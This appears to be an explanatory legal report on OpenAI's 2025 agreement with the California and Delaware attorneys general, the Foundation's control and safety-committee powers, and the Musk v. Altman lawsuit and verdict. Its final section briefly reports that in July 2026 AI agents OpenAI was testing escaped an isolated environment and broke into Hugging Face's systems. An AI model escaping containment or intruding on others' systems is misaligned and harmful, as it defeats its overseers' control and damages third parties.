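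The MOU works like a contract in that both parties agreed to resolve disputes in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end it without the other's written consent. If the Foundation broke a promise, the attorney general would sue and ask a judge to order it to comply. Damages would be of little use, since the state loses no money when a committee lacks staff or a report comes late. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statements, argues in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI* that the explicit terms give the attorneys general new grounds to sue. Previously they would have had to prove that directors had breached a broad duty, such as loyalty to the mission.

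The MOU is weaker than a court order. A judge can hold someone who disobeys an order in contempt, but no judge approved the MOU, so breaching it only gives the attorney general grounds to sue. The non-objections also don't settle whether the recapitalization was lawful. The day after the deal closed, Elon Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was right that they had not ruled on the conduct, and the MOU doesn't restrict lawsuits by others. Whether Musk had standing to sue was a separate question.

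California Attorney General Rob Bonta promised not to object to the deal if the nonprofit's board approved it, OpenAI had left out no material facts, and nothing at OpenAI had changed enough to make its information out of date. The last condition has no end date. Read literally, it might allow the attorney general to object after any major change at OpenAI. A judge would more likely apply it only to changes before the deal closed, because OpenAI's business changes constantly and the promise would otherwise give the company very little protection.

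If OpenAI's information turns out to be false, the attorney general could challenge the recapitalization as well as enforce the individual terms. But investors have held their new shares since October 2025, and a judge would hesitate to take them back. Bonta also reserved all his rights, so he can still use his office's ordinary powers under charity law.

Delaware's document is a statement of position by its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who issued it on condition that OpenAI make the commitments. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that both attorneys general kept the right to go to court over a dispute. Jennings would most naturally sue in the Delaware Court of Chancery, relying on both the commitments and the directors' duties under Delaware law.

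### Control of the company

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, a separate class of shares that lets the Foundation's board appoint and remove the company's directors, not through its 26% stake. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, explains that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Obsolete and some other early accounts incorrectly described the Foundation's power to remove directors as exclusive.

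The Foundation's ordinary shares count in a vote to remove a director, so removing one against its wishes is difficult. If the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about nine-tenths of the other 74% must vote in favor to reach the required 66.7%. They could not reach it without Microsoft's 27%. Removal becomes easier as the company issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks. If that stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the remaining shares could remove a director the Foundation supported. The Foundation could then appoint a replacement, but the threat of removal could still discourage directors from putting the mission first.

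As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

1. amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend the article of its certificate that states its mission;
3. sell the company or its material assets;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create other stock that votes in the election of directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B; or
6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

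The Foundation has no approval right over most business decisions, including partnerships, prices, lobbying and the choice of chief executive, unless they involve safety and security.

Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, the company's board can fire the chief executive only if two-thirds of its non-employee directors agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The trade newsletter was reporting an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. Before the change, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. In September 2026 the company had eight non-employee directors, so six would have had to agree. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, but nine of its own ten directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

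OpenAI also promised that the company would have the same mission as the Foundation and would publish the OpenAI Charter. In the charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions". The 80,000 Hours summary of Whitmer's interview treats this commitment as binding. Not For Private Gain's written statement, which Whitmer co-wrote, says the commitment would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The second reading fits the MOU better, since OpenAI promised only to publish the charter and described it as the principles the company "will use".

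The Foundation would normally enforce its own control rights. If the company sold a major asset without approval, the Foundation could ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to block or undo the sale, because the approval rights are in the company's certificate as well as in the MOU. If the Foundation's directors refused to act, an attorney general would sue them for neglecting the charity's purpose.

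### Safety decisions

The company's directors usually balance profit against public benefit, but on safety and security its certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won.

But neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general has publicly defined "safety and security". In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a warning from The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI might treat pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as commercial matters. Suppose the company wants to release a model a month early to beat a competitor. The directors must ignore the revenue at stake if they treat the date as a safety decision, but they may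 consider it if they treat the date as a business decision.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can require the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under a contract between the Foundation and the company, the SSC also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation must give the attorney general that contract and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, though the MOU doesn't specify how many days in advance.

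The SSC's exact powers are hard to know from outside because they depend on the contract and on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, and OpenAI had published neither by September 2026. The MOU gives the SSC oversight of model development as well as release, but the only drastic step it names is halting a release. It is less clear whether the SSC could also stop a training run or an internal test. This uncertainty became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

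The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the company's directors. The other members can be company directors. In November 2025 the SSC had four part-time members, Kolter and three company directors (Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman). In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Steven Adler, a former head of a product safety team at OpenAI, said the SSC needs more independence to work well.

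If the company released a model that the SSC had blocked, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract or remove the company's directors. Shareholders with at least 2% of the company, worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, could also sue on its behalf if directors ignored the mission. Few investors with that much money at stake would sue to make the company give less weight to profit, so it is hard to name a likely plaintiff other than the Foundation.

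An attorney general has a harder job if the SSC approves a dangerous release. The office would have to show that the SSC's members acted for commercial reasons or neglected their duties, and the MOU does not require them to record their reasons. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require such records at the time of each important decision. Without those records, a lawsuit would depend heavily on emails and testimony.

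OpenAI separately promised to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The promise has no standard or target, so OpenAI could do very little and still argue that it had complied.

### Independent and separate directors

A director may be independent of management without being separate from the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who meets that test. Obsolete counted four directors who might fail a strict version of the test: Sam Altman, as an employee, and three others who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth.

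By late October 2026, the Foundation had to have at least two directors without seats on the company's board, one of them the SSC's chair. The Foundation's board had ten members in September 2026, so eight could still have served on both boards.

Directors who sit on both boards must serve the mission and the public at Foundation meetings. At company meetings they may also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. The Foundation promised to have them attend annual training on these differing duties, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The company must also have written policies on conflicts of interest. Only independent directors may serve on its committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance.

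An attorney general could easily enforce the requirement for a second separate director, because it sets a number and a deadline. A judge in San Francisco could order the Foundation to appoint one. Challenging a finding of independence would be harder, because the MOU leaves that judgment to the company's board. The attorney general would have to argue that no reasonable board could have made that finding, or that a particular director had put the company's interests ahead of the charity's.

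### Staff, research and technology

The company must give the Foundation free access to the staff, research, models and other technology that it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation could use these rights to supply the SSC with engineers who can test a model.

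In practice, the Foundation has to ask the company for resources, so directors who serve on both boards would be asking a company they also run. Whitmer argues that the SSC needs its own permanent, independent staff. Borrowed engineers might understand the company's models better than anyone hired from outside, but they would be checking the work of colleagues they expected to rejoin.

If the company refused a reasonable request, the Foundation could sue it under their services agreement. If the Foundation never made a request, an attorney general would have fewer grounds to act. The attorney general could argue that the directors breached their duty of care by leaving the SSC understaffed, but would have to prove that the understaffing made oversight inadequate.

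### Meetings, notices and reports

Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. Senior company staff must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. The meetings mean the office doesn't have to wait for a complaint or a news story to learn of a problem. But they are private, and the attorney general still depends on OpenAI for much of the information.

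The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review a transaction that requires notice and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. This eases the office's budget problem, but the MOU's reimbursement provision doesn't cover other work, such as routine checks on whether the SSC is doing its job.

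The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Delaware does not normally require public benefit corporations to report to the public, so this goes beyond the usual rules, though the attorneys general didn't specify what the report must contain. A court could order OpenAI to publish a late report or attend a missed meeting, but it would have more trouble making OpenAI write a candid report.

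### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

The MOU leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether to surrender the Foundation's Class N stock. The board might do so if, for example, the company's bankers thought new investors would pay more without it. Mowshowitz asks what would happen if Altman wanted the board to surrender the stock.

The board would first have to decide whether it owed the attorney general notice. The notice rule covers a "change of control", but the MOU does not define that term, and the rule does not mention surrendering the stock. The Foundation could argue that control had not passed to anyone if it gave up the shares and no single investor took its place. The attorney general would have the better argument, because the MOU makes the Foundation's control depend on holding Class N stock. The notice rule would plainly apply if the surrender involved a charter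 amendment ending the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors.

Suppose the Foundation sends a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. Because it arrives after 5 p.m., it counts as filed on Monday 8 March, and the board cannot consent before 29 March. If the notice left out a material fact, such as a payment to the Foundation, it would not count as filed, and the 21 days would not have started.

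The attorney general could use that time to demand more information, hire a bank at the Foundation's expense and negotiate. The office has no veto, so to stop the surrender it would have to ask a judge for an injunction, arguing that control of the company is a charitable asset and that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the mission. Directors with seats on both boards might have to prove that the deal was fair, as the directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* did. They could answer that the proceeds, or a better-funded company, would do more for the mission than their votes.

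Delaware's attorney general would receive a similar notice and could sue in the Court of Chancery. Under *Oberly*, staying silent could ratify the deal.

Delay would be harmful in either state. Once the Foundation gave up the stock, it would lose its six approval rights, including its power to stop the company from rewriting its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the mission-only safety rule is in the same article of the certificate, so the Foundation could no longer protect that rule either. The SSC's contract might survive, depending on its terms. The attorney general could still sue afterward, but would have to ask a judge to take voting rights away from investors who had paid for them.

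If the Foundation surrendered the stock without giving notice, the attorney general could sue for breach of the MOU. A judge could order the Foundation to try to restore its rights, but the company and its new shareholders would not be parties to the MOU.

### What the MOU leaves out

The MOU sets no minimum payout for the Foundation. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning ways for society to withstand the risks of AI, but gave no timetable. The pledge isn't in the MOU, which excludes any other understandings on its subject, so the attorney general could not enforce it as a term of the agreement. US tax law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. If that rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have had to spend about $6.5 billion a year, based on its original $130 billion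 stake.

The Foundation also doesn't have to keep a minimum shareholding. It could sell all its ordinary shares and keep control through Class N stock, and the 21-day rule would not obviously apply. New share issues can also shrink its stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to 22.3%. That stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, so the Foundation's holding can gain a lot of value even as it is diluted. But dilution reduces the Foundation's share of future growth and its ability to defend company directors in a shareholder vote.

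The MOU sets no penalty for a breach, so the attorney general must ask a judge to devise a remedy. By contrast, SB 53, California's AI safety law, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework, though even that maximum is small for OpenAI.

The most serious omission is a majority of Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's broadest power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, but this means little if most of the people using it are appointing themselves. A majority of separate directors could dismiss a company board that neglected the mission. Two out of ten can object and alert the attorney general, but they can't outvote the rest. However, directors who don't sit on the company's board would know less about the company and might act on poor information.

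### The objections and the answers

Critics complained mainly about the overlap between the boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more cautious. He found it unusual for a minority shareholder to oversee a company in this way and said the SSC's value would depend on who served on it and how active they were.

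Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly answered the complaint, because an attorney general can enforce it. Both attorneys general gave a similar answer. Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Lawyers for the two states had argued that the company's public mission must survive the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In an announcement published by the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings said the commitments required "primacy for safety and security". These assurances of enforcement depend on future attorneys general being willing to sue one of the most valuable companies in the world.

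OpenAI did not give CalMatters details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. In response to broader criticism, board chair Bret Taylor said the nonprofit remained in control and now had a direct path to major resources. OpenAI also says its structure ties those resources to the company's long-term value, but that tie, like the warrant, gives the Foundation a reason to favor growth.

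California's own interests raise a different concern. The MOU's opening recitals, which are background and not promises, describe OpenAI's value to the state, including thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits and growing tax revenue. The promise to keep both headquarters in California is binding, but the directors' duties and the mission take precedence over it. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Obsolete contrasts this with an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving if the restructuring failed.

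An attorney general may reasonably welcome jobs, but the test under *Holt* is whether a plan serves the charity's purpose, not whether it benefits the public. The recitals give critics a reason to ask how much the state's economic interests influenced Bonta, but they don't prove that he applied the wrong test, since most of the MOU concerns the mission.

In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control and giving the company the flexibility to compete. Mowshowitz thought the Foundation had received far too little equity but was "reasonably happy" with its control rights, which he considered about as good as one could hope for once OpenAI had decided to convert.

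Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry that the Foundation may have too much power. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they argue that people who can override investors and answer to nobody may harm both the investors and their own cause. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board announced in 2021 that the company would stop licensing its ice cream for sale in Israel. Its parent, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, then gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure in the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023. It nearly destroyed the company, and safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

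Two failures are little evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's structure has changed since 2023. Firing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, and shareholders can remove some company directors. But investors still cannot dismiss the Foundation's own directors, and the SSC can halt a release worth billions of dollars. Fried and Reiter acknowledge they do not know whether this insulation is good for society. They also accept the more common criticism that such boards may do too little, because directors must stay on good terms with investors, founders and employees who own shares.

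## Musk v. Altman: a donor tries to enforce the charity's purpose

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and his fellow co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in Oakland. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI had breached the trust by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business, and that a donor could enforce the trust. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI, so Musk's suit offered the best chance of a court ruling on whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on that question.

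### The gifts and their alleged conditions

Musk gave about $38 million, more than 25% of all donations OpenAI received. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017. He also paid $12.7 million for office space, starting in 2016 and continuing until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out these facts in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

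Musk said he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. The judge had dismissed his claim that OpenAI broke an express contract, so he relied on emails and founding documents. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they adopted a for-profit form three months later "then it was a lie".

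In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts were unrestricted and that his supposed conditions only repeated public commitments in its certificate of incorporation and charter. Everyone who gives to a charity relies on commitments like these. OpenAI's tax filings had reported no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected.

OpenAI accepted that a charity's stated purposes bind its property, but said that enforcing them was the attorney general's job. The two sides were therefore arguing largely about who could sue. The conditions Musk claimed to have imposed were also stricter than OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, which promised open-source technology only "when applicable".

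### The refused injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked the judge to block an early version of the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI had not obtained the approval of the two attorneys general and might never get it. That December Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. Jennings, whose authority over the charity was undisputed, took no position on whether the plan was lawful, but she made clear to the judge that she was already examining the deal and could go to court herself.

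Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025. She was uncertain whether Musk's dealings with the other founders had created a trust, but wrote that if they had, fairness would favor protecting it. She also provisionally accepted that Musk could sue as a settlor, the person who creates a trust, citing a "modern trend in that direction". She offered him an early trial, and his lawyer Marc Toberoff said he intended to accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

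Two other decisions left Musk with only the claims based on his own gifts. In May 2025 the judge dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. Musk had also applied to California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator, but the office turned him down.

### Why the judge let a donor go to trial

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which allows a decision without a trial when no factual dispute could change the outcome. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. Her reasoning on standing is the most useful part of the case for future donors.

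The second edition of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust unless he had a special interest in it. The third edition, in a volume from 2012, lists settlors among those who may sue. The judge reasoned that *Holt*, the 1964 case about the osteopathic college, had made the second edition part of California law, and that California courts now look to the third as its update. *Holt* also contains a passing remark that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes have an interest in the trust.

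She also relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor in that case had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at one medical school, and the gift's terms would send the money to another school if the first broke them. A California appeals court let the donor sue.

OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the third edition's rule on settlors, and that a federal judge must apply existing state law, not predict changes. It read *Holt* and *L.B. Research* as requiring a right to get the property back, which Musk admitted he didn't have. The judge had the better reading of *L.B. Research*, since the money in that case would have gone to another school, not back to the donor. But that donor had a written agreement specifying the consequence of a breach, and Musk had nothing as definite. OpenAI was also right that the main recent case she cited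 concerned a trust's potential beneficiaries, not donors. California's Supreme Court could still reject her conclusion.

Musk also had not paid OpenAI directly, which complicated his claim. He gave at first through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He then used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that the funds, not Musk, had therefore created any trust. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court ruled that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees.

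Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* because the donor in that case had never kept any right to advise on fees, whereas Musk had kept and used the right to recommend OpenAI. Nobody had identified a time when a fund refused him. She also pointed out that under OpenAI's argument, a great many charitable trusts would lose a possible enforcer merely because the money had passed through an intermediary.

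### Had the gifts created a trust?

Under the third Restatement, a gift to a charitable corporation creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the corporation's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes.

The judge answered that a condition can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does. A donor who gives a research hospital money for medical research creates a trust, even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. She found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions, and left that question for trial.

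The hospital comparison is imperfect because a condition that a gift fund medical research restricts only that money, while Musk's alleged conditions would have restricted what the whole organization could become. If a donor's expectation that a charity will stay true to its mission is specific enough to create a trust, nearly every donor creates one, and the Restatement's exception for general gifts covers little. The judge didn't have to decide how far her reasoning extended, because a finding that Musk had set no conditions would have ended the matter.

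She also ruled that California's statute on who may sue over a charitable trust applied to OpenAI, even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. She held that the internal affairs doctrine did not prevent this, because California had the stronger connection to OpenAI, whose main office, activities and charitable assets were there. According to OpenAI, no court had applied that statute to an out-of-state corporation before. Her ruling should help California's attorney general argue that the state's charity laws reach the Foundation. It probably helped Musk too, because Delaware courts still follow the older rule against donor suits.

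### The solicitation statute

Musk's second argument for a trust relied on California's charitable solicitation statute, which requires charities to use donations for the purposes they declared when asking for them. He argued that if OpenAI had solicited his gifts, the statute itself created a trust that he could enforce. The parties were still disputing this after the trial had begun, and *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (MLex, 2026) reports that both filed briefs on it on 30 April.

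OpenAI wanted the judge to keep this theory from the jury. It argued that the statute only restates existing trust law, which the attorney general enforces. The statute also excludes appeals to a charity's own members, and Musk had been a member of OpenAI until February 2018. OpenAI said it never asked him for money after that, though he kept paying the rent.

OpenAI had a strong argument that Musk was not a member of the public the statute protects from misleading appeals, because as co-chair he helped decide what the charity would promise. An outside donor who gave in response to a public appeal would have a better claim, although courts have so far left enforcement of the statute to the attorney general.

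### Money for Musk, then money for the charity

In January 2026 Musk sought more than $100 billion from the nonprofit for himself. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion he attributed to Musk's contributions. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, so an award of that size would have taken most of the assets of the charity Musk was suing to protect.

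On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed the remedies he was seeking. He now asked for the defendants, including Microsoft, to return their gains to the nonprofit, and for three other orders. OpenAI (2026) called the change an ambush.

| What Musk asked for in April 2026 | OpenAI's objection |
|---|---|
| Return all wrongful gains to the nonprofit | The judge had already ruled that Musk could not sue on its behalf. His expert had not calculated gains for any other OpenAI defendant. |
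| Remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers | California lets only directors, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. |
| Keep future product releases, fundraising and transactions under the court's supervision | The supervision would have no end and would displace the attorneys general. |
| Undo the October 2025 recapitalization | Musk had not tried to stop it, and his own nonprofit expert said his concern was with earlier restructurings. |

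The new remedy suited a charity case much better, because courts ordinarily make trustees who misuse a trust's property restore it to the trust. But OpenAI had identified a real problem with donor suits in general. A donor who asks for the money back hurts the charity, and one who asks for it to go to the charity appears to be bringing the charity's own claim. Allowing settlors to sue would achieve little unless a court could order payment to the charity, so the judge's two rulings on standing were hard to reconcile. The trial went ahead without a final answer.

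### The trial and the verdict

Musk started with 26 claims. By the end of the trial, the jury had three to consider. Two were against OpenAI and its founders, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and one was against Microsoft for aiding the breach. Nine jurors heard about three weeks of testimony in April and May 2026. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision, and she planned to decide any remedies without the jury.

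Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after he started a competitor, xAI.

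The verdict form had eight questions, and the first ones were about whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the trust claim, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so the claim was too late if that date fell before August 2021.

The evidence on timing was mixed. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He also testified before the trial that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being swindled. In Musk's favor, the draft announcement said investors should "never expect a profit", and no evidence showed that Altman had told him the size of the profit caps or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible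 to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

On 18 May the jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 a.m., according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They unanimously found that Musk had filed both claims too late. Wazzan, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, was already testifying about remedies when the clerk interrupted. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding immediately, saying, "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (quoted in WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

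OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision substantive, and Molo called it technical. Savitt was right that the jurors made a factual finding about what Musk knew or should have known. But that finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, because a donor who waits too long to sue can lose even if the charity did wrong.

### What remains undecided

No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether he attached conditions or whether OpenAI broke them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors did not need to consider separately whether Microsoft helped or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. No one ruled on whether the recapitalization was lawful.

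Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the decision set a precedent for looting charities. That overstates the decision's effect, since the verdict did not approve any of OpenAI's conduct. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed report that he had filed the appeal and no known appellate ruling. He may have had to wait, because federal appeals courts usually hear a case only once every claim in it is resolved. The judge had reserved other claims for a second phase, including antitrust claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims.

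An appeal would be difficult. DW reported that the judge suggested this after the verdict, because timeliness was a question of fact and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he found a legal error, perhaps in how the judge explained the time limit to the jury. An appeal would also put at risk his main success, the January ruling on standing, because OpenAI could defend the verdict by arguing that he never had standing. Other donors might then be unable to rely on that ruling.

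### Should donors be able to sue?

The usual argument for donor suits is that officials may fail to act. Musk's case is an awkward test of that argument, because both attorneys general spent more than a year reviewing the restructuring and won changes to it. But neither publicly challenged the 2019 transfer central to Musk's complaint, in which OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

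Musk's suit also made public information that the attorneys general had not released. An OpenAI witness testified that the 2019 profit cap, which investors had to reach before the nonprofit received the remaining profits, was "north of $250 billion". If investors' caps had still totaled $250 billion in 2025, the Foundation's 26% stake would have been worth less than its old claim once OpenAI's total value passed about $338 billion ($250 billion / 0.74). The total cap was probably higher by then, because later investors had their own caps.

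The judge's order also gives the terms of Microsoft's investments. The caps on Microsoft's returns, of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, add up to the $92 billion the press had reported, but the largest was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. Microsoft therefore gave up more in the recapitalization than the $92 billion figure suggests, which makes the exchange look somewhat less generous to it. Outsiders trying to judge whether the Foundation got a fair price learned more from this lawsuit than from either state's announcement.

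However, a donor may have reasons to sue that have nothing to do with the charity. Musk owned a competing AI company, and in February 2025 his investor group had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets. A victory could have removed his rival's chief executive and put its product releases under a court's supervision. Dana Brakman Reiser had warned of competitors using charity suits this way. But a bad motive doesn't make a claim false, and few disinterested donors could pay for two years of litigation against one of the world's most valuable companies.

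Repeated lawsuits from a determined rival also take money and attention away from a charity's purpose. Musk had filed an earlier suit in state court in February 2024 and dropped it that June, a day before a hearing. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed that case in June 2026, Musk's second loss to OpenAI in four weeks. xAI appealed in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The trade-secret case has nothing to do with charity law, so narrower donor standing would not have prevented it.

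Donor suits can also take control away from the public's representatives. Musk asked a federal judge to undo the recapitalization. If he had won, a private plaintiff would have overturned a bargain that two elected officials had made for the public. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general to investigate Musk. A charity can reasonably report a competitor's misconduct to its regulators, but smaller donors might hesitate to complain if they thought the charity would respond by asking the state to investigate them.

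*Holt* suggests a compromise, since it lets people other than the attorney general sue but requires the attorney general to be a party. A court could let a donor bring evidence of a broken condition, send any money recovered to the charity, and give great weight to the attorney general's view of the remedy. This would remove most of a rival's financial reward for suing, but the rival could still benefit from distracting a competitor.

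Most of OpenAI's other early donors would face the same time-limit objection that defeated Musk, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019. A donor might argue that the October 2025 recapitalization was a new breach with its own three-year period, but would then be challenging a deal that both attorneys general had decided not to oppose. California's attorney general has ten years to sue and could in principle challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029.

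## OpenAI after the agreement: the first year of supervision

After Elon Musk lost his lawsuit in May 2026, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were again responsible for holding OpenAI to its charitable purpose. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both states issued subpoenas, and on 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Those laws allow fines and court orders but ordinarily provide no way to remove a charity's directors.

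### Two directors out of eleven

Much of the public evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promises comes from its critics. Around the first anniversary of the memorandum of understanding (MOU), campaigners published *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI's conduct under the agreement. The campaigners are probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because they cite their own May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter to him from that coalition. One member, LatinoProsperity, helped lead the 2025 petition to move the nonprofit's assets out of OpenAI's control. If EyesOnOpenAI did publish the site, the graders opposed the arrangement from the start. OpenAI is not known to have replied to them publicly.

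The MOU gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have at least two directors without seats on the company's board. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The Foundation met the requirement on 9 September, almost seven weeks early, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The campaigners call this the bare minimum and suspect it was a publicity move, because OpenAI was then facing heavy criticism over the Hugging Face break-in.

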